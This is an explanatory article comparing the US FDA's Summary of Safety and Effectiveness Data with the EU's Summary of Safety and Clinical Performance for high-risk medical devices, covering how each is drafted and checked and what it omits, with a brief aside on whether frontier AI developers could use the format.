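# Public safety summaries for medical devices, and whether frontier AI could use the format: the FDA's SSED and the EU's SSCP

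## What the two summaries are and which devices need one

A medical device is any instrument, implant, machine, test or piece of software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose. Examples range from sticking plasters to pacemakers. The World Health Organization estimates that about two million different kinds are on the world market, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), and no regulator could examine them all closely. So regulators sort devices by risk and most closely examine those that could kill or badly injure a patient if they failed. The manufacturer of such a device must submit a great deal of evidence before selling it. Most of it stays confidential, but the public gets a summary.

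The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues a Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED) when it rules on a device. In the European Union, the manufacturer writes a Summary of Safety and Clinical Performance (SSCP), and a private certifier checks it.

### Risk classes and the routes to market

American law divides medical devices into three classes. Class I holds the simplest ones, such as elastic bandages, and most of these go on sale without FDA review. Most Class II devices take a route called 510(k), after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, usually without submitting clinical data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*.

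Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm, and these generally need premarket approval (PMA). The company must supply evidence that the device itself is safe and effective for its labeled use, not just that it resembles an older product. The FDA may send the application to a panel of outside experts, who discuss it at a public meeting. The agency has 180 days from filing to respond, though a major amendment can extend that.

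The EU sorts devices into four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest), and no EU agency approves them. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the manufacturer of a device above class I applies instead to a notified body, a private or semi-public organisation that a member state has designated to certify devices. The manufacturer pays the notified body's fees. The notified body audits the manufacturer, examines its documents to a depth that depends on the risk class, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. The manufacturer then puts the CE marking on the product to declare that it meets EU law, and may sell it in every member state. By December 2025 member states had designated 51 notified bodies under the MDR.

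EU governments supervise the notified bodies that certify devices, but don't certify devices themselves. Under the MDR as adopted in 2017, each member state with notified bodies must have an authority that reassesses each one at least once a year, with an on-site audit, to check whether it is competent and independent.

### The full file and the public summary

Behind each summary is what can be called the full file, meaning all the evidence that the manufacturer submitted to whoever checks the device. The FDA's *PMA Application Contents*, a web page for applicants, gives an idea of the scale. A PMA application has to contain:

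- the results of laboratory and animal tests
- the clinical studies, with tabulated data from the forms on individual patients, and copies of the forms for every patient who died or dropped out
- an account of the manufacturing methods, detailed enough for a specialist to judge the quality control
- a bibliography of published reports on the device's safety or effectiveness, whether adverse or supportive.

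The application also opens with a summary of about 10 to 15 pages, written by the company. The SSED is a separate document that the FDA produces later, although the agency tells applicants that a well-made company summary can serve as the basis for it.

In Europe the full file is called the technical documentation. It includes the design test reports, the risk management file, the plans and reports for following the device after sale, and the clinical evaluation report, which is the manufacturer's internal assessment of all the clinical evidence. The main guidance on the European summary comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of member-state representatives chaired by the Commission. *Summary of safety and clinical performance* (2022), which is not legally binding, tells manufacturers that everything in an SSCP should come from the technical documentation. A notified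 body can therefore trace any statement in the summary back to a document, but outside readers can't and have to trust that someone has checked.

### Where the two duties come from

Congress created the U.S. requirement for a public summary in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which also introduced premarket approval. Injuries from the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive sold in the early 1970s, had helped persuade legislators that risky devices needed review before reaching patients.

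Section 520(h)(1)(A) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, requires "a detailed summary of information respecting the safety and effectiveness of a device". The public must have access to the summary as soon as the FDA issues an order approving a PMA, denying one or withdrawing an approval. The summary covers information that the company submitted and that the FDA based its decision on, and it must include any adverse effects on health.

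Congress told the health secretary to write regulations to this effect. The resulting regulation, 21 CFR 814.44, dates from 1986, and its current text is in the eCFR under *Procedures for review of a PMA*. It requires the FDA, when it approves a device, to post a notice on its website saying that the detailed summary is available.

The same section of the Act suggests why the public gets a summary rather than the file itself. Subsection (c) protects the trade secrets and confidential business information that companies give the FDA, except for what subsection (h) releases. Together, the two subsections look like a bargain in which the company keeps its file private and the public gets an account of it. Congress also limited how much the summary could help competitors. A rival cannot use a published summary to establish that its own device is safe or effective, and the FDA must wait six years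 after an approval before it can use the data in the application to approve another company's device.

The European requirement came four decades later, in Article 32 of the MDR, which the EU adopted in 2017 and began to apply on 26 May 2021. The earlier directives had no equivalent. Part of the background to the reform was the scandal over PIP, a French company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding a valid certificate. The reform aimed for more openness as well as stricter checks, and the Medical Device Coordination Group describes the SSCP as one of several means to openness.

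Under Article 32, the manufacturer must write a summary that is clear to the intended user and, "if relevant", to the patient. It submits the draft to the notified body with the rest of its documentation. The notified body validates the draft (roughly, confirms that it is complete and agrees with the full file) and uploads it to EUDAMED, the European database on medical devices.

The two summaries have similar names but different purposes. The SSED required by American law sets out the evidence behind an FDA decision, along with the agency's own analysis, so it comes close to a statement of reasons. The SSCP required by Article 32 describes a device and what its manufacturer knows about it, and has to stay accurate as that knowledge changes. It does not give the notified body's reasons for granting the certificate.

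### Which devices need one

In the United States, two kinds of application lead to an SSED. The original PMA is a company's first application for a device. The panel-track supplement is for a major change to an approved device, usually a new use. Supplements for smaller changes do not lead to an SSED. A panel-track supplement's SSED can refer to the earlier one for unchanged laboratory data, so getting all the information on an older device may require reading several.

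The law requires a summary for denials as well as approvals, but an application can fail without being denied. If the FDA finds serious deficiencies, it can send a "not approvable" letter, and the company may then withdraw. The agency also treats an application as withdrawn if the company doesn't respond to the letter within 180 days. In either case the FDA issues no order, so the law requires no summary. Europe has a similar gap, because the notified body uploads the SSCP along with the certificate, so no SSCP is uploaded for a device that fails to get one. Both collections therefore consist very largely of summaries for devices that passed, which matters when using them as evidence about the quality of checking.

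Devices that reach the American market by other routes have other public documents:

- **510(k) clearance.** The FDA posts either a 510(k) summary, which the company writes, or a 510(k) statement, in which the company promises to send its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks; the FDA's *21 CFR 807 Subpart E* has a section on each.
- **De Novo classification.** For a new type of low- or moderate-risk device with nothing on the market to compare it to, the FDA publishes its classification order and a decision summary.
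- **Humanitarian device exemption.** For a device that treats or diagnoses a condition affecting no more than 8,000 people in the United States, the FDA publishes a Summary of Safety and Probable Benefit, so named because the company does not have to prove effectiveness.

The EU requires an SSCP for all class III devices and all implantable devices, except custom-made ones (made for one named patient) and investigational ones (still in clinical study). Including implantable devices of every risk class widens the scope considerably. Sutures, surgical staples and some dental implants need an SSCP even though they are in class IIa or IIb. So do some products with no medical purpose, such as certain cosmetic implants, which the MDR brings under the same rules. Tests on blood or tissue samples fall under a separate but related regulation, which has its own similar summary.

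A device can therefore need a summary in one system but not the other. A replacement heart valve is class III in both the United States and Europe and needs both summaries. An ordinary artificial hip is class III in Europe and needs an SSCP, but most hips sold in the United States were cleared through 510(k) and have no SSED.

The European list is limited for now because many older devices are still sold under certificates from before the MDR, and a manufacturer needs an SSCP only once it applies for a certificate under the new law. The transition period for these older devices runs to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class. The Commission has also proposed narrowing the SSCP requirement, and the European Parliament is due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

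### How the two compare

The American column below is based mainly on the statute and the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness (SSED) Template*, the form that FDA reviewers fill in. The European column is based on Article 32 and the Coordination Group's guidance.

| | SSED (United States) | SSCP (European Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Author | FDA reviewers, often working from a company draft | The manufacturer |
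| Owner | The FDA | The manufacturer |
| Checker | The FDA itself; no outside body | A notified body, which the manufacturer pays |
| Reader | The public in general, though the text is technical | Clinicians and other intended users; also patients, in a separate lay section, for most implants and for class III devices that patients use themselves |
| Timing | On the FDA's order | Draft with the application; publication with the certificate |
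| Language | English | Languages of the countries of sale, plus English; the notified body checks only one version |
| Updating | No routine revision; a panel-track supplement gets a new SSED | Review at least once a year for most devices, with changes where needed |

People sometimes describe this kind of document as "developer-drafted, regulator-checked". The phrase is handy, but it fits neither summary.

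The FDA tells applicants that they are not responsible for completing or submitting the SSED. Many send a draft anyway, and the FDA instructs its reviewers to put any such draft into the agency's own format. The final SSED is an FDA document containing the FDA's assessment of the results, so the agency is responsible for anything misleading in it, even if the applicant wrote the first draft.

In Europe, the manufacturer drafts the summary, owns it and has to keep it current. A certifier checks it, but the certifier's income comes from the companies it certifies, and no public authority has to approve the text before it appears. The independence rules and yearly audits exist partly to manage that conflict of interest. How well they do so is open to question, and it matters to anyone thinking of copying the European arrangement, which is the cheaper of the two for a government to set up.

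Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in a position similar to a device manufacturer's. They hold most of the evidence about how dangerous their models are and have commercial and security reasons not to release all of it, so outsiders depend heavily on the developers' own accounts. The device summaries interest people who work on this problem because somebody other than the company has read the confidential file and taken some responsibility for the public version. The FDA's SSED has also existed for about fifty years, so it has a track record to study.

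## Drafting the US summary and having the FDA rewrite it

An SSED often starts as the company's text. The company must write a summary for every PMA, and 21 CFR 814.20 requires it to cover what the device is for, how it works, the alternatives, the marketing history, the studies and the company's conclusions from them. For each study, the company must describe the objective, the design, how it collected and analysed the data, and the results, "whether positive, negative, or inconclusive" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Premarket Approval of Medical Devices*, 1996).

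Officially, this summary is separate from the SSED, but people in the industry often treat the two as one. *Beginning at the Beginning* (Hoang, 2023), a regulatory consultant's slides for an industry workshop, lists the SSED first among the things a company provides in a PMA. *Premarket Approval Applications (PMA) and Humanitarian Device Exemptions (HDE)* (Duggan, 2021), slides by a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the SSED as an FDA document but adds "But company drafts". According to Duggan, companies that file a PMA in instalments, known as modules, send an SSED with each one, and the SSED sent with the clinical data is a compilation of executive summaries.

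In 2008 the FDA described the SSED on its website as "originally submitted by the applicant and modified by FDA". The agency complained that companies' drafts too often covered only the positive aspects of the device and contained marketing language. When a draft needed heavy rewriting, staff often asked the company to redo it, which led to an "edit-rewrite exercise". None of this is on the FDA's current page for applicants, where the agency presents the SSED as its own work. The FDA still warns companies there against promotional claims and biased presentation in the summary they submit. The work has probably changed less than the FDA's account of who is in charge of it, since the agency's instructions to reviewers still cover what to do with a company's draft.

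### What reviewers do with the draft

The FDA received only 47 original PMAs and panel-track supplements in fiscal year 2022, compared with nearly 3,800 applications for 510(k) clearance, according to figures in Hoang. The company pays a fee ($441,547 for an original PMA in fiscal year 2023, less for a small business), but it can't take the application to a different agency if it dislikes the result.

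A team reviews each application. Headlee's FDA training slides, *Introduction to the Premarket Approval Application (PMA) Program*, list a lead reviewer and specialists in clinical medicine, statistics, engineering, animal studies, microbiology, manufacturing and epidemiology, among others. By day 90 the team either keeps working with the company on problems or sends a letter listing major deficiencies, which puts the application on hold. Inspectors also audit the clinical data, visiting the company and some of the doctors who ran the trial. The FDA's *PMA Review Process* lists preparing the SSED as part of this in-depth review, so whoever edits the company's draft has colleagues who have examined the data behind it.

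The reviewer works from an 18-page template, document 04379 in the FDA's internal filing system. The public copy is undated and carries a warning that the current revision is held internally, so reviewers may be using a newer one. The reviewer rearranges the company's draft under the template's seventeen headings, and the agency's PMA staff send back any SSED that doesn't follow them. The stated reason is to keep a "level playing field for Industry". The reviewer must also remove any claim that the clinical study results don't support.

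Red text in the template is for the reviewer, who deletes it. Black text goes into the published document, and there is a lot of it, including the main conclusions. One prewritten sentence states that the data support a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, so its presence in a published SSED shows only that the FDA approved the device, which readers already know. Information about how strong the case was is in the parts the reviewer had to fill in.

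The FDA describes the template's contents as general recommendations to reviewers and allows for exceptions. The Act requires much less, so most of the duties described below are internal policy, which the agency could change without asking Congress.

### The device and its use

The first seven headings are general information, indications for use, contraindications, warnings and precautions, device description, alternative practices and procedures, and marketing history.

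The indications for use are the conditions and patients that the device is for. They have to match the approved labelling word for word and describe the population the company tested the device in. This ties the approval to a particular use, so a reader can check every later result against it. But reviewers don't have to record what the company first asked for, so if the FDA narrowed the indication during the review, the SSED may not show it.

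Contraindications are situations in which the risk of using the device clearly outweighs any benefit. Reviewers list known hazards in this section and leave out theoretical ones, so "No known contraindications" may partly reflect how little the hazards have been studied.

The SSED's section on warnings and precautions is a single pre-written sentence that refers the reader to the labelling. Near the end, the document also refers the reader to the labelling for directions for use and hazards, and to the approval order for post-approval requirements. Duggan lists negotiating the labelling among the last steps before approval, so a second copy of the warnings in the SSED could easily end up contradicting the labelling. But someone who reads only the SSED sees none of the warnings. Companies can also change the labelling after approval, while the SSED stays the same, so readers need the current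 label for the current warnings.

In the device description, the reviewer explains what the device does and lists its main components. Some products also have functions that the FDA doesn't review, which is common with software. For these products, the FDA explains in a standard paragraph that it assessed such functions only where they could harm the reviewed ones or where the labelling counted them as a benefit. This is useful because a reader might otherwise assume that the FDA had examined the whole product.

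The last two of these headings require less information than they seem to. Reviewers have to list all the approved alternatives but don't have to compare them with the device, and the pre-written text adds only that each "has its own advantages and disadvantages". For the marketing history, they name the countries where the device has been sold and state whether anyone has withdrawn it for safety or effectiveness reasons. The FDA tells applicants to leave out withdrawals due to poor sales or "physician disfavor". Doctors sometimes dislike a device because it works badly, so a marketing history that lists no withdrawals is fairly weak evidence that the device works well.

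### Laboratory tests and possible harms

The eighth heading covers the harms the device could cause. Reviewers list those that might reasonably occur if enough people were treated, including harms known from similar devices or published reports. Frequencies are optional, so the list can put a sore arm next to a stroke without showing how likely either is. A long list may mean only that this type of device has been around for a long time.

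The ninth heading covers the laboratory and animal tests. For each test, the reviewer gives the method, the purpose, the acceptance criterion (the result that counts as a pass) and the outcome. The FDA's sample entries are for a pacemaker lead, the wire that carries current to the heart. In one entry, a circuit in the lead should have a resistance of 35 ohms, plus or minus 10, and the result is "Passed".

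Including the criterion is useful, because an engineer would learn almost nothing from "the lead passed electrical testing." But the entry doesn't give the measured resistance, so a lead at 35 ohms and a lead at 44.9 look the same. Reviewers don't have to explain who chose the criterion or why, and they leave out any part of it that is a trade secret. A column of passes shows that the device met its targets, but readers have to trust that the targets were demanding.

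### The clinical studies

The tenth heading, on the main clinical studies, is usually the one to read first. The reviewer must give the dates of treatment, the number of hospitals, the type of control group, whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment, and the statistical plan, including the reason for the sample size. The reviewer also defines success, both for one patient and for the study as a whole, so a reader can see whether the study met its goal.

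**Negative results.** The FDA instructs reviewers to present the evidence "both positive and negative", and repeats this for the clinical studies. The company must do the same in its own summary. At the workshop where Hoang spoke, Stacy Monza of the FDA told companies that evidence is rarely perfect and that they should point out the problems and justify them. The reviewers also have the full file, so they can see results that a company could leave out of a brochure.

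There are two ways around this that don't require dishonesty, though, and one is the choice of studies. Reviewers spend most of the space on the study that "supplied supportive data" for the decision, and can treat pilot studies more briefly. Foreign trials and other extra data may go under a later, optional heading. So may departures from the study protocol and signs of bias among the investigators, even though these can matter a lot. A disappointing foreign trial that the FDA decided not to rely on could get a line or two, or nothing.

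The other is the choice of endpoints, the outcomes that a study measures. Reviewers include those that are clinically meaningful and contributed to the final decision. If a trial measured eight outcomes and only five contributed to the decision, the instructions allow the reviewer to leave out the other three. A reader would need the trial's protocol or its entry in a public registry to learn about them.

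Reviewers have to state how many patients enrolled and how many were available for analysis at the final visit, with a table or diagram, and define each group used in the analysis. The intent-to-treat group is everyone assigned to a treatment, while the evaluable group is usually those with usable results at the end. Suppose 200 people enrol, 160 come back for the last visit, and the device has worked in 144 of them. The success rate is 90% of evaluable patients, or 72% of those who enrolled if all the missing patients count as failures. The true rate is probably between the two, but people sometimes stop coming back because the treatment failed. The pre-written sentence on effectiveness refers to "evaluable patients", so the higher figure may well come first, though readers can work out the lower one from the table.

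The reviewer compares the sex, age, race and ethnicity of the study's patients with those of Americans who have the disease. If the two groups differ a lot, the reviewer has to justify applying the results to everyone.

Reviewers have to list every adverse effect seen in the study, with the number and rate of each, ideally next to the figures for the control group. They also describe device failures and their causes, and any design changes the company made because of adverse events during the trial. They may choose a cut-off, such as events that occurred in more than 1% or 5% of cases, but the wording leaves it unclear whether the cut-off applies to the list itself or only to the fuller discussion of device-related events.

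If the cut-off applies to the list, it can remove many events. In a trial of 300 people, a 1% cut-off removes anything that happened to three or fewer. An event with a true rate of 1% would affect 500 people if 50,000 later received the device. What gets removed also depends on how the investigators named the events. They might record one underlying problem as "stroke", "temporary stroke" and "speech difficulty", and each could fall under 5% even when the total is well over it. The FDA seems aware of the danger, since it tells reviewers of novel devices with small studies to consider how much a rare event would matter in the wider population, but it leaves the decision to them.

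**Effectiveness and subgroups.** After the effectiveness results, the reviewer adds the FDA's own clinical assessment of whether the rates are acceptable. A company can't write that assessment, or at least can't sign it.

The summary then gives results by sex, age, race and other characteristics. Reviewers state whether the study was large enough to detect differences between these groups, and if no one did an analysis, they must say so explicitly. This is a good rule because readers can easily mistake silence for reassurance. The usual mistake is to read "no significant difference" as "no difference" when the trial included only 20 women. Reviewers must also disclose when the case for using a device in children rests on data from adults or from children of another age.

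### Investigators' money and the panel's vote

Under the eleventh heading, the reviewer reports how many of the trial's investigators worked for the company and how many had other financial interests in the outcome. These interests are of four kinds: payment that could depend on the result, other significant payments, ownership of rights in the product, and a significant shareholding in the company. FDA statisticians then check whether the interests affected the results. If there are doubts, the reviewer describes what the agency did about them, such as auditing the data, asking for a new study or dropping a hospital from the analysis.

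The published figures are counts of people, without names or amounts. An investigator who treated half the patients counts the same as one who treated two. The statisticians' check deals with some of this, but readers see only its conclusion, which is another pre-written sentence when the statisticians find no problem.

The thirteenth heading, which follows the optional one for supplementary clinical information, covers the advisory panel of outside experts. The panel votes on whether the device is safe, whether it is effective, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The reviewer gives the tally for each vote and a link to the meeting summary. The votes don't bind the FDA, but if the agency rejects one of the panel's recommendations, including one on approval itself, the reviewer is supposed to explain why. The reviewer also describes what the company submitted to address the outstanding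 problems and whether the FDA accepted it.

The account of the advisory panel's recommendation is the only part of the SSED that records an independent opinion from outside both the company and the FDA. Without it, the SSED would be much closer to a plain description. An official who overrules the panel has to explain why in a public document, and readers can compare that explanation with what the experts said, because the panel met in public.

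Many devices have no panel, however. The FDA generally convenes panels for the first device of a kind and stops once it understands the issues that kind raises. Under the eCFR's *§ 814.44 Procedures for review of a PMA*, a company can still insist on a panel unless its application largely repeats what one has already seen. Without a panel, the FDA has no outside opinion to depart from. Where there was a panel, its members voted on the company's proposed indication, so if the FDA later approved a narrower use, a 9–3 vote in favour was not a vote on the approved use.

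### Weighing benefits, risks and uncertainty

The fourteenth heading holds the conclusions, and Hoang quotes the definitions of the legal terms they use. There is reasonable assurance of safety when valid scientific evidence shows that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. There is reasonable assurance of effectiveness when such evidence shows that the device will give clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population. A well-controlled trial counts as valid scientific evidence, but so can a study without matched controls or well-documented case histories by qualified experts.

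Two devices can therefore end up with the same concluding sentence on very different evidence. What should tell them apart is the benefit-risk determination. The reviewer sets out the type, size, probability and duration of the benefits, does much the same for the harms, and then discusses other factors that bear on the balance. Uncertainty comes first in the FDA's list of these, and it has four parts:

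- the quality of the study's design
- the quality of its conduct
- the robustness of the analysis
- how far the results apply to other patients.

The other factors include the severity of the disease, the alternatives, the patients' tolerance for risk and the novelty of the technology. They belong together because how much uncertainty is acceptable depends on what else the patient could do. Doctors might reasonably use a poorly understood device on someone who will otherwise die within months, but not on someone with mild back pain.

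The FDA explains its approach at more length in *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019). At the same time, it updated a second guidance, *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), and added a worksheet for staff to record their assessments. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory affairs, reported that the FDA wanted the worksheet to make decisions more consistent.

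In the SSED itself, though, the reviewer doesn't have to rate or quantify the uncertainty. The reviewer could satisfy the instruction by writing "Some uncertainty remains about long-term performance," which wouldn't help a doctor. A helpful paragraph might explain that only 40 patients had reached two years, that a third of the control group had dropped out, and that the result disappears if the missing patients did badly, but the instruction doesn't require that detail. Either version is followed by the same pre-written conclusion that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks.

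The last three headings are short. Under the FDA's decision, the reviewer gives the approval date and any clinical conditions attached to the approval, such as a further study, and a standard sentence confirms that the factory passed inspection. The approval specifications section consists of the references to the labelling and the approval order mentioned earlier. The seventeenth heading is the reference list.

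### How much of the company's draft survives

No published study appears to have measured how much of a company's draft the FDA keeps. The practitioners' slides establish only that companies write drafts. The FDA's complaints in 2008 suggest it was rewriting a good deal then, but they are almost nineteen years old.

Judging roughly from the headings, the descriptions in a typical SSED are probably close to the company's wording, and the judgments are more likely to be the FDA's own. In 2008 the FDA reserved the panel's recommendations, the agency's decision and the approval specifications for its own staff to write. The current template adds other passages that only the FDA can supply, such as its view of the effectiveness results and its evaluation of the investigators' finances. A company can draft nearly everything else, including the device description, the test tables and the account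 of the trial.

If so, the main danger is what the company left out. A reviewer who edits a draft starts from the company's selection of facts, and it is easier to cut an exaggerated claim than to notice a missing table. The FDA's team has read the full file, which makes omissions easier to catch, but it also has a deadline. When there is no panel, the agency aims to decide 90% of these applications within 180 days of its own review time, so reusing a decent draft must be tempting.

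Under 21 CFR 814.9, correspondence about a PMA becomes available for public disclosure once the FDA has approved the device, subject to confidentiality rules. A researcher could use this rule to obtain a few dozen drafts and compare them line by line with the published versions to see what changed.

### Who answers for the text

The company is responsible for what it tells the FDA. The applicant or an authorised representative signs the PMA, and the rules on false statements are broad. The eCFR defines a statement of material fact as one that tends to make the device's safety or effectiveness look more probable. A false claim of this kind counts as a false statement, and so can "silence or an omission" that would lead a reasonable person to a particular conclusion, whether or not the company meant to mislead anyone. If the company reports a 95% success rate and leaves out a second trial in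 which the device failed, it may have made a false statement even if every number is correct.

The FDA can refuse to file an application that contains a false statement of material fact, or deny it approval under the eCFR's *§ 814.45 Denial of approval of a PMA*. It can also deny approval if the company won't let inspectors see, copy and verify its records, which makes a false statement harder to hide. If the agency learns of the false statement after approval, the Act allows it to withdraw the approval. A false statement to a federal agency about a material matter is also a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1001 if it is made knowingly and willfully, whereas the device rules don't require intent.

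These rules also seem to cover a company's draft SSED, because a PMA legally includes all the information submitted with it. They don't cover the SSED that the FDA publishes. If the application includes a bad result and the FDA reviewer leaves it out of the published summary, the company has made no false statement and has no obvious reason to complain. Members of the public can ask for a review of the approval, but they would first have to know that something was missing.

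## Drafting the EU summary for clinicians and patients

In Europe the manufacturer writes the summary, and nobody rewrites it. Article 32 of the MDR gives only a short list of contents, so manufacturers work from MDCG 2019-9, guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG). The version in force is Rev.1, from March 2022. The group drafted Rev.2 in 2024 but hasn't issued it. In June 2026, MDCG's *Management of SS(C)P in EUDAMED after mandatory use* (2026) described the revision as still in progress. *MDCG guidance, in plain English*, a list from the compliance software company OpenRegulatory that runs to November 2026, still gives Rev.1 as the current version. The draft mainly changes how manufacturers update, translate and publish the summary, so the rules on content would probably stay the same.

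The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer would be unwise to ignore it. In *Guidance on MDCG 2019-9*, Smirthwaite, a consultant who contributed to the guidance, warns that regulators will look for conformity with every recommendation. The white paper covers the 2019 version, but Rev.1 barely changed the rules on content. At least one notified body, BSI, has its reviewers use a checklist based on the guidance, including the advice on style, according to its *Summary of Safety and Clinical Performance (SSCP)* (2023).

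### What goes into each section

The Coordination Group recommends a template with eight sections and a revision history. It names the source document for some sections, and the other sources in this table are inferred from what the sections contain.

| Section of the SSCP | Main source in the full file |
|---|---|
| 1. Device and manufacturer | Device description and registration details |
| 2. Intended purpose | Instructions for use, or clinical evaluation report |
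| 3. Device description | Design documents |
| 4. Risks and warnings | Risk management file and instructions for use; clinical evaluation report for the frequencies |
| 5. Clinical evaluation and follow-up | Clinical evaluation report; plans and reports on follow-up after sale |
| 6. Alternatives | Clinical evaluation report |
| 7. User profile and training | Instructions for use |
| 8. Standards applied | List of standards in the technical documentation |

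The first section identifies the device, its risk class, its manufacturer, its notified body and the year of the first certificate. The notified body is named because of past scandals, when, as Smirthwaite recalls, people kept asking who was certifying the failed devices and where they could find out more.

In the intended purpose section, the manufacturer states separately what the device does and whom it is for. A stent holds an artery open, but a doctor also needs to know which arteries it is for, how severe the disease should be and which patients to exclude. In the past, purpose statements often covered only the function. Smirthwaite adds that the indications for many older devices were too broad, including patients for whom the balance of benefit and risk was unclear or unfavourable.

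The device description explains how the device works and which materials touch the patient's tissue. The manufacturer must also describe earlier generations of the device and give the reasons for each change. For example, if a company redesigned its hip implant to reduce a known clinical risk, readers learn that the earlier model had a problem. Some of them may have treated patients who still have the old implant.

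One SSCP can cover several devices. Bicon's 2023 SSCP for its dental implants lists about a dozen kinds of implant and abutment (the connector between implant and crown) on its first page. BSI accepts such groupings but warns that each added device can make the document less clear. A dentist who uses one of the implants has to work out which results apply to it.

The manufacturer has to give more information about risks than an FDA reviewer does. It has to include the warnings and precautions themselves and say how likely each harm is and over what period, since "5% of implants fail" means something different after one year than after ten. The section also covers any field safety corrective action, such as a recall, with its date and circumstances.

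The Coordination Group wants the manufacturer to disclose where the frequencies come from, because some sources are much weaker than others. Suppose a company has sold 10,000 implants and received 30 reports of fractures. The rate is 0.3% if doctors reported every fracture, but 3% if they reported one in ten. The guidance requires a company that uses such reports to say so and to consider under-reporting. Clinical studies have a more reliable count of patients, though Smirthwaite points out that patients in studies may be more prone to a given harm than patients in general. Notified bodies often send this part back for more work.

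How many risks the summary should list is disputed. Article 32 requires information on "any residual risks", meaning those that remain after the manufacturer has done what it can to control them, and the Coordination Group's guidance doesn't exclude any kind of risk. Smirthwaite argues that, read literally, this could mean thousands of entries, many of them purely theoretical. Another part of the MDR refers to residual risks "which are required to be communicated", which suggests that manufacturers can leave others out. Smirthwaite advises companies to justify their cut-off by what matters to patients and clinicians. The guidance does require the summary to include at least every risk in the instructions for use. But the manufacturer also writes the instructions, so a risk missing from both documents would be noticed only if the notified body checked the risk management file.

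### The clinical evidence

The fifth section is the longest in the guidance. The manufacturer should summarise every clinical investigation of the device from before it received the CE marking. For each one, the Coordination Group lists what to include:

- the design, the objectives and the length of follow-up
- the primary and secondary endpoints
- the number of patients and their main characteristics
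- the benefits and side effects, with frequencies over time
- the percentage completeness of follow-up
- limitations, such as a high dropout rate
- device deficiencies and replacements.

On paper, the European list is stricter than the FDA's template, which allows leeway on pilot studies and endpoints. A company that followed the list would have trouble hiding a disappointing secondary endpoint. But an SSCP's author, unlike the FDA reviewer, has a product to sell, so the stricter list may or may not produce a franker document.

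Some manufacturers bring a device to market largely by showing that it is equivalent to an older one and relying on the older device's clinical evidence. The manufacturer must then say so in the SSCP, name the older device and its maker, and state whether that device has an SSCP in EUDAMED. If it doesn't, the manufacturer summarises that evidence in its own SSCP. According to Smirthwaite, this part of the guidance responds to a belief among doctors that many high-risk devices relied on chains of equivalence claims that led back to a device with no data. The guidance also groups evidence by source, so that a doctor can see how much of it concerns the device itself.

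An overall summary follows the individual studies, with a benefit-risk assessment for each indication. The manufacturer should give a measured outcome and a success rate for every clinical claim in its instructions and advertising. For example, a company that advertises "faster recovery" should be able to point to a figure for recovery time in its SSCP, and a doctor who can't find one has reason to ask about it.

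The section ends with post-market clinical follow-up, the studies and data collection that continue once the device is on sale. Here the manufacturer describes emerging risks, unexpected failures and any unanswered questions, and explains how it will investigate those questions. In its template, the FDA asks reviewers to discuss uncertainty, but an SSCP should also contain a plan for reducing it.

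### Alternatives, training and standards

In the sixth section, the manufacturer compares the benefits and risks of its device with those of other treatments. The FDA doesn't require its reviewers to make this comparison. The comparison is useful to a doctor choosing a treatment, but the company is judging its competitors. The Coordination Group tries to limit the bias by asking manufacturers to support any claim about the "state of the art", for example with guidelines from medical societies.

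The seventh section describes the experience and training that users need. The eighth lists the technical standards the manufacturer applied, with the year of each and whether it applied the standard in full or in part. Smirthwaite reports that the clinical experts who helped with the guidance had wanted details of the testing, but manufacturers don't have to provide them or explain which part of a standard they skipped. An engineer will usually learn more from the laboratory tests in an SSED.

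### Unfavourable and unpublished results

Everything in an SSCP should come from the full file, including anything the manufacturer adds to the required contents. Additions must not be promotional or make the summary harder to read. The summary must also cover unfavourable and inconclusive results. The Coordination Group treats this as a duty under the MDR rather than as advice.

The full file includes research that never appeared in a journal. If a company ran three trials before certification and published the two successful ones, all three belong in the SSCP. For trials outside the EU's registration system, the summary should also refer readers to a publication or a trials database. This is an improvement on the earlier directives. Smirthwaite explains that under those, a doctor who doubted the published evidence could ask the notified body about it, but the notified body couldn't disclose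 anything without the manufacturer's consent.

The same rule can also keep evidence out. If an independent surgeon publishes a series of bad results and the company's literature search misses it, the SSCP can't include it until someone adds it to the file. Weak evidence may be left out too. The guidance covers "all the available clinical data", but Smirthwaite wouldn't normally expect an SSCP to include data too weak to support a conclusion. Leaving such data out is reasonable if the company holds good and bad results to the same standard. But the company makes the first judgment of quality, in a clinical evaluation report that the public can't read, and it could judge unfavorable studies more harshly.

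Many companies also hold back numbers. In drafts that Smirthwaite's consultancy reviewed, too little objective evidence was the third most common error. Companies worried that their device would compare badly with similar ones, or that competitors would benefit. Smirthwaite warns that the notified body will question vague summaries, which will delay the certificate.

### The lay section

The Coordination Group interprets "if relevant" in Article 32 as calling for a separate patient section, starting on a new page, for implants that come with an implant card and for class III devices that patients use themselves. The implant card tells patients which device they have in their body. The guidance is inconsistent about products with no medical purpose, such as cosmetic implants. One sentence says patient information is always relevant to these products, but the next leaves the decision to the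 manufacturer. BSI considers the patient section necessary for them.

For any other device, the manufacturer decides whether to include a section for patients, and BSI expects a written justification if there isn't one. Implants that don't need an implant card include sutures, staples, dental fillings, screws and plates, so someone with a metal plate in a broken ankle may find only the text for surgeons. The same is true for a patient whose cardiologist uses a class III catheter inside the heart and then removes it.

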